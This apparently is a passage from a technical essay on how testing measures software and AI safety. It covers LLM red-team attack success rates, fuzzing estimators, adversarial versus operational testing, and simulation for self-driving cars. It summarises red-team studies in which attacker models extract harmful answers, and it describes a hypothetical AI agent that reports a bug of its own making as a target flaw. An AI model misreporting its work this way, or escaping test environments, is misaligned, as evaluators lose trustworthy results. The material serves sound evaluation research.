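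To test the Korean language model A.X K2, annotators and participants in an in-house event wrote 224 adversarial prompts, 78% of them conversations that built up to the harmful request (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Another model judged the answers. In the mode without extended reasoning, the attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the previous version.

Models can also carry out the attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacker model working without a human expert took days to obtain 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. These counts include only answers that at least four of five judge models confirmed as harmful.

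Human attackers try the attacks they think of, and an automated attacker can keep repeating attacks that already work. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who trained an attacker and a defender against each other and saw the variety of attacks shrink. A defender trained this way may become good at resisting a few kinds of attack while the attacker stops trying the others.

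### What a search can prove

One counterexample disproves a claim that failure is impossible, provided that the failure is real. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes its own test program, crashes it through a bug in that program and reports the crash as a flaw in the target. A simulated near-collision can likewise come from an error in the simulator. Someone has to replay and check each finding before it counts as a failure.

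A search that finds no failures does not show that none exist, because a different tester, or one with a larger budget or more access, might find some. For example, a tester who can read the source code may find in an hour a failure that an outsider missed in a month. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can state any degree of confidence that none exists. This argument is compatible with the confidence bounds in the previous section because those bounds limit only how often a program fails.

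Formal verification can prove that failures are absent, but only from a mathematical model of the system. Lee and colleagues note that it scales poorly to large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system.

### Why attack success is not a failure rate in use

Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot with 500 attack prompts, and 100 of them produce dangerous advice, an attack success rate of 20%. Staff and patients then use the chatbot ten million times. Only 500 of those uses, or one in 20,000, resemble the attack prompts, and the chatbot fails on 20% of them. If it never fails on anything else, it fails 100 times in ten million uses, or once in every 100,000.

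More generally, let q be the share of real uses that resemble the attacks, a the failure probability on those uses and b the failure probability on all others. The failure probability per use is

θ = qa + (1 − q)b

Red teaming can estimate a, but only if the attack prompts are typical of the real uses they resemble. It does not estimate q or b. If a successful prompt spreads online and q rises to one in 200, users will encounter the failure once in 1,000 uses, even though the chatbot and its attack success rate have not changed. A developer could also block every attack prompt, reducing a to zero, while the chatbot still gave bad advice in one in every 100 ordinary conversations.

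*A Red-Team Study* argues that, with millions of interactions a day, a success rate like the one it measured means a steady stream of harmful outputs "reachable by anyone willing to iterate". The study shows what a persistent attacker can obtain, but the number of harmful outputs depends on how many people attack the model and how hard they try.

An attack success rate depends on how the testers count successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate is usually the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. In one earlier comparison, a method with 392 attempts per goal scored 89% and a rival with one attempt scored 31%.

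Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain requests from another study, in which 31% had succeeded against the older model Llama 2 when asked once. They submitted each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers more random, and counted it as a success if any answer qualified. The success rate was 83%, though a different judge may account for part of the difference. Many of the requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

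An imperfect judge can make equally safe models appear to differ. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it wrongly flags more harmless answers from one model and misses more harmful answers from the other, so their measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) at first counted every answer that was not a refusal. A revised version counts only answers that the judge also labels harmful, and its success rates are lower for the same models.

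These problems make attack success rates hard to compare, but repeated attempts still matter because someone who wants to misuse a system can try 392 times. For that threat, 98% is a more relevant figure than 1%. Aviation's security standards call for refutation (covered in a later section) for the same reason.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have not yet seen. Böhme applied their methods to fuzzing by treating each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. If n inputs have exercised f₁ paths exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input will take a new path is

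U = f₁ / n

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimator during wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Species seen only once are better evidence of unseen species than common ones are, because the sample probably missed others that are just as rare. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 40 paths have appeared exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of taking a new path.

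Böhme shows that, if no error has appeared, this figure is also an upper estimate of the probability that the next input will reveal one. For a fuzzer that draws every input independently, the formula in the previous section gives a stricter limit of 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for tracking progress, because it measures how quickly the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour.

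Both figures apply to the fuzzer's next input, not to a user's. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same estimator to defects that users encounter in beta tests. If users encounter defects 2,000 times and ten defects appear only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new defect is 0.5%. This estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. A regulator who wants 95% confidence would need a wider margin and beta testers who are representative of later users.

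Coverage-guided fuzzers also break the estimator's assumption that the probability of each path stays the same. Suppose a random input has a one in a billion chance of passing a header check. Once the fuzzer has saved a file that passes, altered copies of it may reach a bug behind the check once in 10,000 tries. Earlier inputs had almost no chance of reaching the bug, so they are a poor guide to what the fuzzer will find next, a problem called adaptive bias.

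Böhme's 2018 experiments, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, suggested that the bias was fairly small and shrank over time. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that estimators that assume a fixed search substantially understate the risk, and that an engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

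Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the estimate can also be far too high when a fuzzer does not adapt, because one run of a program can enter a thousand blocks of code for the first time. In their illustration, the 100th run raises the number of blocks seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to an impossible 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such block, which gives 3 runs out of 100, or 0.03. Across eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth of its original size.

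The estimates were much less accurate for fuzzers that adapt. One existing estimator put the chance of reaching new code at least 100 times too low on every program. Another was on average about 70 times too high, and the researchers' improved version of it about 30 times. An estimate that is too high wastes computer time, while one too low can lead a team to release a dangerous program. None of these estimators is accurate enough yet to provide a failure probability for a safety case.

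### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. Lee and colleagues ran most of their ACAS X searches for a fixed number of iterations. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a dollar budget for checking whether an AI agent can break into the environment that tests it. If $10,000 of attempts fail, the evaluators treat the environment as effectively secure, though this doesn't guarantee that it is. The result also becomes less reliable as models improve, because the same money buys a stronger search.

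A team can instead stop testing when the estimated chance of a new discovery falls below a threshold, but the length of testing then depends on the estimator. In Lee and Böhme's trials on the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The ordinary Good–Turing estimate reached that level after almost six hours, and the corrected estimate reached it after 7.2 minutes.

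In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme proposes that certifiers set such thresholds and state the conditions on the certificate. The estimate would be useful for security, but it would apply only to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's.

### Seeded faults

A team can test the searcher by planting faults in a copy of the program and counting how many the searcher finds. Suppose the team plants 50 faults, and the searcher finds 40 of them and 12 real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the searcher found about 80% of the real faults too, so there were about 15 and about three remain.

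That assumption is the weak point, because programmers tend to plant the mistakes they can think of, while the real faults that survive to this stage are often ones nobody anticipated. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one. A search that misses ten simple planted faults is inadequate, but one that finds all 50 planted faults could still miss up to about 6% of equally difficult faults, at 95% confidence, and any share of harder ones.

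Researchers can also use planted answers to test the estimators. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes artificial programs in which the researchers know how much code a fuzzer can reach, because there is no general way to work this out for real programs. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest creating new test tasks with tools that inject vulnerabilities into real code. They warn that if a model creates the tasks and a similar model attempts them, both may overlook the same kinds of flaw.

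### Why a fixed attack suite goes out of date

Developers often save successful attacks and run them against each new version. This works well for a known fault. A test that types 0010 into the pump will show whether the freeze has come back in any later version. But it is a mistake to take a good score on the saved attacks as evidence about attacks in general. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists eight untested assumptions in research on attacks against machine learning, and ranks the belief that a fixed suite represents safety as the most consequential.

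A suite loses value as developers train models to resist it, as its contents enter the training data, and as attackers invent methods it does not include. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) shows that published attacks can quickly stop working. Earlier papers had reported success rates of up to 98% against models that operate a computer, but handmade versions of several of those attacks succeeded 0 times in 40 on newer models. This result is weak evidence about attacks designed for the newer models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) finds that fixed, one-shot attacks often understate vulnerability compared with attacks that adapt during a conversation.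 Developers also can't assume that a newer model is safer. In Mitra's tests, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4.

One remedy is to let the suite change. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a set of attacks on models that operate phones, uses the results of each run to focus on tasks where attacks have not yet succeeded, and adds tasks aimed at the weaknesses it finds. But if the attacks change between versions, a lower success rate may mean that the model improved or the new attacks were weaker. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set that is regularly updated with tasks based on recent vulnerabilities.

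## Which kind of testing leaves the safer system

Developers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, so one way to compare testing methods is by how often the program still fails after the repairs. Frankl and colleagues call this measure delivered reliability. Most earlier comparisons measured how likely a method was to find at least one failure, which counts a fault that users will never encounter the same as one they encounter every day.

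In their model, fault i causes a failure in a share qᵢ of real uses, and each adversarial test has a probability dᵢ of hitting it. The fault survives T adversarial tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T. The expected failure probability after the repairs is therefore

E(θ) = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T, summed over every fault.

Operational tests hit each fault as often as users do, so qᵢ replaces dᵢ:

E(θ) = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

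The formulas assume that the tests are independent, that the oracle detects every failure and that no input triggers two faults. They also assume that both testers would make the same repair, and that it removes the whole fault without adding a new one. Frankl and colleagues consider identical repairs unrealistic, because how a tester chose an input can affect her guess about the cause. A tester who freezes the pump by typing leading zeros may change the software only to strip them out, and miss another way of triggering the freeze.

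### A worked comparison

Suppose a pump has one common fault, A, which causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and 100 rare faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million uses. One team runs 3,000 operational tests. Another runs 3,000 adversarial tests, which expose all the rare faults but trigger A only once in 10,000 tests on average. Developers repair the faults each team finds.

The operational team has a 95% chance of finding A (1 − 0.999^3,000), but only a 0.03% chance of finding any particular rare fault. The adversarial team has a 26% chance of finding A.

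| | Average number of faults found | Expected failures from A in 10 million uses | Expected failures from rare faults in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | – | 10,000 | 100 |
| After 3,000 operational tests | 1 | 497 | 100 |
| After 3,000 adversarial tests | 100 | 7,408 | 0 |

Operational testing leaves an expected failure probability of about 6 in 100,000, and adversarial testing leaves about 74 in 100,000 despite finding 100 times as many faults. To match operational testing, the adversarial team would have to hit A about once in 1,060 tests, nearly as often as ordinary use does.

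This ranking treats all failures as equally bad. If A only makes the screen flicker, while each rare fault causes a fatal overdose, the pump would still kill about 100 patients in 10 million uses after operational testing. After adversarial testing it would kill none, though its screen would flicker thousands of times. The operational team would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of finding any given lethal fault.

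The two methods leave equal expected harm when a failure from a rare fault does about 69 times as much harm as a failure from A. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out of their model but note that the same analysis could be applied separately to failures of each severity. Separate analyses are better for a safety-critical product, because in a single total many harmless failures can hide a few fatal ones.

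### When each method wins

With only one fault and equal numbers of tests, adversarial testing is better whenever d, the chance that an adversarial test hits the fault, is greater than q, the chance that an operational test does. If the tests differ in cost, the comparison is between d times the number of adversarial tests the budget allows and q times the number of operational tests it allows. If an adversarial test costs ten times as much, perhaps because an expert has to design it, it must be more than ten times as likely to hit the fault for adversarial testing to be better.

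When a program has many faults, adversarial testing is sure to be better if it is more likely than ordinary use to trigger each one. Frankl and colleagues think most testers' faith in searching for bugs rests on believing that this condition holds, which they call a very strong assumption. Adversarial testing is also the only realistic way to improve a program whose remaining faults are all extremely rare, though testers may look in the wrong places.

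Operational testing has the advantage when a search for faults concentrates on ones that hardly affect users. In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and repairing faults but the program becomes no more reliable in use. If a tester can run only one test, it should be the one most likely to hit the most common fault. With more tests, it is worth spreading the effort over rarer faults too.

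Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In one of their examples, a program has one fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and 19 that each cause one once in 10,000. The adversarial tester divides her tests equally among 20 areas of the program, one for each fault. She is good at triggering the common fault and very bad at triggering the others. After 400 tests, the program's expected failure probability is 2.3 in 1,000 with her method and 2.5 with operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has lowered the probability to 0.7 in 1,000, while hers is stuck at 1.9.

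Another example shows how good a tester's intuition may need to be. A program has one fault that fails once in 100 uses and five that each fail once in 1,000, and its total failure probability must fall to one in 100 or less. The developers can meet this target by removing either the common fault or all five rare ones. The adversarial tester aims one test at each fault, with a 1% chance of hitting the common one. If she never misses a rare fault, she always meets the target. If she hits each rare fault 70% of the time, her chance of meeting it falls to 18%, and at 50% it falls to 4%. Six operational tests have a 6% chance of meeting it. They find at least one fault only 9% of the time, compared with 97% for the tester who hits each rare fault 50% of the time.

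### How unequal real faults are

These results matter in practice only if some faults cause failures much more often than others. Edward Adams found very large differences in 1984 when he analysed design errors that IBM customers had reported from 1975 to 1980. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running, and only about 2% would do so more often than once in 50 years. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing relatively few high-rate faults, which users found early in the software's life.

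Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, infers from these data that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. Ladkin mistakes a share of faults for a share of failures. Out of 100 faults with Adams's proportions, the 33 that cause failures least often would together cause at most one failure in about 150 years, while the two that cause them most often would together cause at least one in 25 years. Even if the other 65 faults never caused a failure, those 33 would account for at most about 14% of failures.

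Those rare faults can still matter for safety when many copies of a program are in use. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one pump would cause about 20 failures a year across 100,000 pumps running continuously.

Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine usage. Most fault records lack it, so researchers cannot convert their fault counts into failure rates. Adams's figures are good evidence that faults can differ enormously in how often they cause failures, but they are a poor basis for estimating the proportions of frequent and rare ones in a modern pump or aircraft.

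Finding many faults before release also does little to predict where failures will occur afterwards. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. The testers may have examined those modules thoroughly and removed their faults while neglecting others, but Fenton and Neil could not check this because they had no data on the testing effort for each module.

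### The risk of an unusually bad program

In the worked comparison, operational testing leaves an average of 6 failures in 100,000 uses, but that average hides the much higher rate left by a few campaigns. About 95% of campaigns find A and leave one failure in 100,000 uses, while the other 5% miss it and leave about 101.

Strigini and Pizza also account for variation between programs. Before testing, nobody knows which mistakes the programmers made, so a method that suits one program may fail on another written to the same specification. Their main example has 10 possible common faults and 20 possible rare ones. Each common fault has a 10% chance of being in a given program and causes two failures in 1,000 uses. Each rare fault has a 90% chance of being present and causes two failures in 100,000 uses. An adversarial test has a 1.35 in 10,000 chance of hitting each fault that is present, whether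 common or rare.

| Number of tests | Mean failures per 100,000 uses, operational testing | Mean failures per 100,000 uses, adversarial testing | Programs with a common fault left, operational testing | Programs with a common fault left, adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 236 | 236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 31 | 78 | almost none | 29% |
| 16,384 | 26 | 26 | almost none | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 19 | 3 | almost none | 1.2% |

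After 16,384 tests, adversarial and statistical testing leave the same average failure rate, but about one in ten adversarially tested programs still has a common fault. After twice as many tests, adversarial testing leaves a much lower average failure rate but still leaves more programs with very high failure rates. A regulator who approves one program for use in thousands of hospitals might reasonably prefer statistical testing, despite its higher average, because it is less likely to leave a very bad program.

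A better-informed tester does not necessarily solve the problem. Strigini and Pizza also imagine a tester who knows exactly where all 52 possible faults in another program would be, but not which are common. She tests each of the 52 places once, in random order. After 40 tests, her average result equals that of operational testing, but 21% of her programs still have a common fault, compared with 3.5% after operational testing.

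The size of this effect depends on the assumption that adversarial testers are no better at finding common faults than rare ones. Strigini and Pizza made this assumption to simplify the mathematics and say they have no evidence that it is typical. Testers who are better than ordinary use at finding every possible fault would leave fewer bad programs as well as a better average.

### Dividing a fixed budget

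Using both methods partly offsets the weaknesses of each. In Strigini and Pizza's example, either method alone gives an expected failure rate of 26 in 100,000 after 16,384 tests. If 2,000 of those tests are operational and the rest adversarial, the operational tests remove about 98% of the common faults, and the adversarial tests then remove about 86% of whatever faults remain. The expected failure rate falls to 5.5 in 100,000, and only about 0.3% of programs still have a common fault.

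Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, developed a combined strategy to overcome the limits of operational testing. They reported that it improved reliability in probability calculations and simulations. Direct evidence from real projects is hard to get because, as Frankl and colleagues point out, running parallel campaigns on the same software to compare results would be prohibitively expensive. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Is Better*, wrote that there were still no clear guidelines for combining operational testing with code coverage testing. Testers therefore have good reason to use both methods, but no established formula for dividing the budget between them.

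Repairs can introduce new faults, which can offset the benefit of removing old ones. In the worked comparison, the adversarial team's findings lead to about 100 repairs and the operational team's to about one. Removing all 100 rare faults lowers the failure probability by one in 100,000. If one repair in 100 introduces a new fault that fails once in 100,000 uses, the repairs add as much failure probability on average as they remove. Adams also warned that fixes could introduce new errors. For most faults found after software had been in use for some hundreds of months, he thought a typical customer would do better to install a fix only after having the problem.

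That advice does not suit a fault that could kill someone the first time it appears. If the rare faults in the pump are lethal and a bad repair would only make the screen flicker, the 100 repairs are worth making. Testers can therefore focus on the most severe hazards, and developers can leave a rare, harmless fault alone if repairing it would mean changing code that controls the dose.

In the model, the order of the two methods has no effect on the final failure rate, because a fault's chance of surviving both is the same either way. But a repair weakens the evidence from earlier operational tests, so it makes sense to search first and then run the operational tests on the repaired version. The regulator's limit determines how many operational tests the team needs, and the remaining testing effort can go to the search. The team also needs to keep some effort in reserve, because a failure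 in the last run means another repair and another run.

A successful campaign may leave a program much safer than the team can show. In the mixed example, the expected failure rate is 5.5 in 100,000, but the team could calculate that only if it knew how common the possible faults were and how likely its tests were to hit them. If the 2,000 operational tests come last and none fails, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 150 in 100,000. To show by operational testing alone that the rate is below 5.5 in 100,000, with the same confidence, the team would need about 55,000 tests without a failure.

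## Combining search, simulation and prior evidence into an estimate

When failures are rare, almost every operational test passes and adds little to the estimate. To measure a failure probability of one in a million to within about 10%, a team needs to see about 100 failures, because the random variation in a count of 100 is about 10. If the tests follow the operational profile, that takes about 100 million runs. A team that has a good simulator and knows what tends to go wrong can sometimes reach the same precision in 10,000 runs.

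### Testing the dangerous cases more often

The technique, importance sampling, is to present dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and then correct for it. As before, Q(t) is the probability that the next use presents input t. Let S(t) be the probability that the simulator presents it. Each failure on input t then counts as

w(t) = Q(t) / S(t)

failures instead of one, and the estimated failure probability after n runs is

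θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(tᵢ), summed over the runs that failed.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and an automated car crashes in a tenth of those cases, or once in a million trips. The tester makes sharp cut-ins happen on one simulated trip in ten. That is 10,000 times the real rate, so each simulated crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. In 10,000 runs there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, which is one in a million. With 100 crashes, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate.

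If S gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the system can fail, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. The estimate from a single test can still be far from the true failure rate.

### A failure that the sampling misses

Suppose the same car also crashes into lorries stopped just over the brow of a hill. This happens on one trip in 100,000, ten times as often as the cut-in crash, so the true crash probability is 11 in a million. The tester doesn't know about the lorries and has made only the cut-ins more frequent. About 9,000 of the 10,000 simulated trips are ordinary, and the chance of at least one lorry crash among them is about 9%.

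In the other 91% of campaigns, the tester reports a crash probability of about one in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. This estimate is about one eleventh of the true value, and the narrow interval doesn't reveal the error. If a lorry crash appears, it counts as 1.1 crashes and raises the estimate to about 112 in a million, about ten times the true value. These errors cancel out when averaged over many campaigns, but a regulator sees the result of only one campaign.

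Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the error can stay hidden in this way. In their example, a disturbance follows a bell curve and the system fails at either extreme, but the tester samples only around one. The estimate settles on the probability of that extreme alone, yet the error calculated from the data usually looks acceptable.

One method is to train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, even if it also encloses some successes, and then to sample near the most likely failure in each part of the enclosed region. This gives an upper limit on the failure probability, but the limit is guaranteed only if making a condition more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This is often untrue in traffic. For example, a car that would hit a pedestrian at one speed may, at a slightly higher speed, pass before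 the pedestrian steps out.

A simpler safeguard is to report the ordinary runs separately. If 9,000 of them produce no crash, the formula for failure-free testing gives an upper limit on the crash probability of one in 3,000 at 95% confidence. The tester can then claim a crash probability of about one in a million from cut-ins and at most about one in 3,000 from everything else. Importance sampling improves precision only for the danger the tester already knew about, so it depends on a good search beforehand.

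### Accelerated driving tests

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce the testing of driving systems, describes importance sampling as common in studies that use simulated scenarios. The best-known example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at selected moments and drive normally otherwise. They used only the critical moments for training, because most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash and the simulated drivers learn nothing from them.

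On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused 3.21 crashes per 1,000 runs, compared with 1.58 per 10 million in natural traffic. Each crash in the trained traffic therefore counted, on average, as about a 20,000th of a crash in natural traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles, and reached the same precision in 156 and 117 tests. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

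One variant of the training method produced traffic that led to an underestimate of the crash rate. A comparison with 234 million simulated runs of natural traffic revealed the error. A team that uses importance sampling because it cannot simulate that many runs cannot make this comparison.

Some of the same researchers have since built the method into a proposed independent test for automated cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that calculates, at each moment, which nearby vehicle is most likely to cause a crash, and makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more frequent. The calculation uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test, so the software may never increase the frequency of a situation that is dangerous only for the automated car.

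Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The runs also exposed unknown faults, including one in which the car got stuck after planning a new path because another vehicle had edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position. The developers fixed this fault after hearing of it.

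At such a high crash rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The result therefore shows that the test can find faults and identify a poor driver, but it is weak evidence that the test can measure the much lower crash rate of a car ready for the public.

Commercial developers may benefit more from searching for failures than from estimating the failure rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a second learned method found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation had found none.

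Importance sampling can also estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues alter a model's weights so that the output becomes common, sample from the altered model and weight each result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. They tested the method on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and the researchers had independent estimates for comparison. The method covers only the randomness in the model's own output, so a developer would still need an operational profile of what users ask.

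### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into a series of more common events. Suppose a collision happens on one simulated trip in a million. Engineers choose six thresholds for the distance to the nearest vehicle, the last being contact, so that about one run in ten gets from each threshold to the next. They start 1,000 runs, save the simulation state when each of about 100 runs crosses the first threshold, and start 1,000 new runs from those states with new random events. They repeat this for the remaining thresholds, then multiply the fractions of runs that crossed at each of the six stages to estimate the probability of a collision.

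If the stages are independent, these 6,000 runs give an error of about 23%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 32,000 runs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a form of this method, called subset simulation, as turning one difficult estimate into a sequence of easier ones. The method works well when danger builds up gradually. If a car suddenly swerves into a wall from a safe distance, there is no earlier stage to select. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can also underestimate the failure probability without any visible sign.

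### When the simulator is wrong

Importance sampling and splitting both measure how often the system fails in the simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimate for cut-in crashes is half what it should be, and running more simulations will not correct the error. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

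Liu and colleagues tried to make their simulated traffic realistic by giving each driver a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle. They adjusted the probabilities of these mistakes until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because they had tuned the simulator to crash data, this agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. It also doesn't show how people would behave around an automated car.

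Some causes of failure were missing from the simulations. Liu and colleagues gave the car the exact positions of everything around it, so the test could not produce a crash caused by the car failing to detect a pedestrian. Feng and colleagues modelled roads and moving vehicles but not the weather.

Real trials can reveal such gaps, but they are expensive. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) compares ways to combine a few real trials with many simulated runs. One method assumes a maximum difference between simulated and real performance, and its result is valid only if that assumption is right. Another measures the difference by running the same trial in simulation and in reality, so the team must be able to match the two closely.

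Chen and Weng propose a method for estimating a robot's failure rate from real trials and several simulators. To test the claim that the robot fails in a share μ of trials, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim before each real trial, using the simulators to set the stakes. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so reaching that sum rules it out with 95% confidence. The values of μ that have not been ruled out form the range of possible failure rates. Better simulators lead to better bets, which narrow this range sooner, but the range is valid even if the simulators are poor. In the experiments, it was about 52% narrower on average than with other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

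The method can't replace real trials when failures are very rare. Even the largest permitted bet multiplies the gambler's money by only 1/(1 − μ) after each success. To reach 20 dollars without seeing a failure, the gambler needs enough successes, n, that (1 − μ)^n is at most 5%, which is the formula for ordinary failure-free testing. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more still takes about 3,000 real successes, however good the simulators are.

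### Counting what engineers already know

A team can also start from evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. A full Bayesian calculation needs the assessor's degree of belief in every possible failure probability, which few experts can supply. Conservative Bayesian inference, the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), needs only one statement of belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

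Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. The limit is then y = 0.0005, and the remaining doubt is x = 0.01. In the worst case consistent with this, the failure probability is exactly y with 99% probability, and otherwise the system always fails. The chance that the next demand fails is then x + y − xy, or about 1 in 95. Nearly all of this comes from the doubt, so the expert's opinion alone is of little use.

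Tests change the result quickly, because a system that always fails would not pass even one. After n demands without a failure, the worst case puts the 1% doubt on some other failure probability z, and the chance that the next demand fails is

[y(1 − y)^n (1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n (1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x]

with z set to make this as large as possible. After 50 clean demands, z is about 2% and the result is 0.000573, or about one in 1,745. Without the expert's opinion, 50 clean demands would support only a limit of about 6% at 95% confidence.

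More testing then brings little improvement. After 1,000 clean demands the figure is 0.000504, and it can never fall below 0.0005, because the worst case assigns no probability below that value. Bishop and colleagues allow a lower figure by letting the expert assign some probability to the software having no faults. If the expert in the example sets that probability at 90% and is still 99% confident in the original limit, 50 clean demands reduce the figure to about one in 8,500.

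The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby have made this probability of fault-freeness central to a theory of certification. In Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, the chance of surviving n demands is

P(survive n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

where p is the probability that the software is fault-free and f is its failure probability per demand if it is not. However large n becomes, the result never falls below p. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that an aircraft's software is fault-free, and it completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. Whatever value f has, the chance of another 1,000 clean flights is at least about 99.7%. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the earlier calculation gave only 50%.

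A successful aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, so 1,000 test flights offer little protection if the software has a fault. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. This explains how airliners can enter service long before anyone could have measured their failure rate, but the early flights that provide the evidence also carry passengers.

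All these calculations depend on the expert's opinion. In the pump-sized example of 50 demands, if only 90% confidence were justified rather than 99%, the result would be 0.00128 instead of 0.000573, and it would take over 500 clean demands to get back to the lower figure. The method is conservative only about what the expert leaves out, so it doesn't correct for overconfidence in what the expert states. Bishop and colleagues say that judgements about development quality often underestimate the uncertainty.

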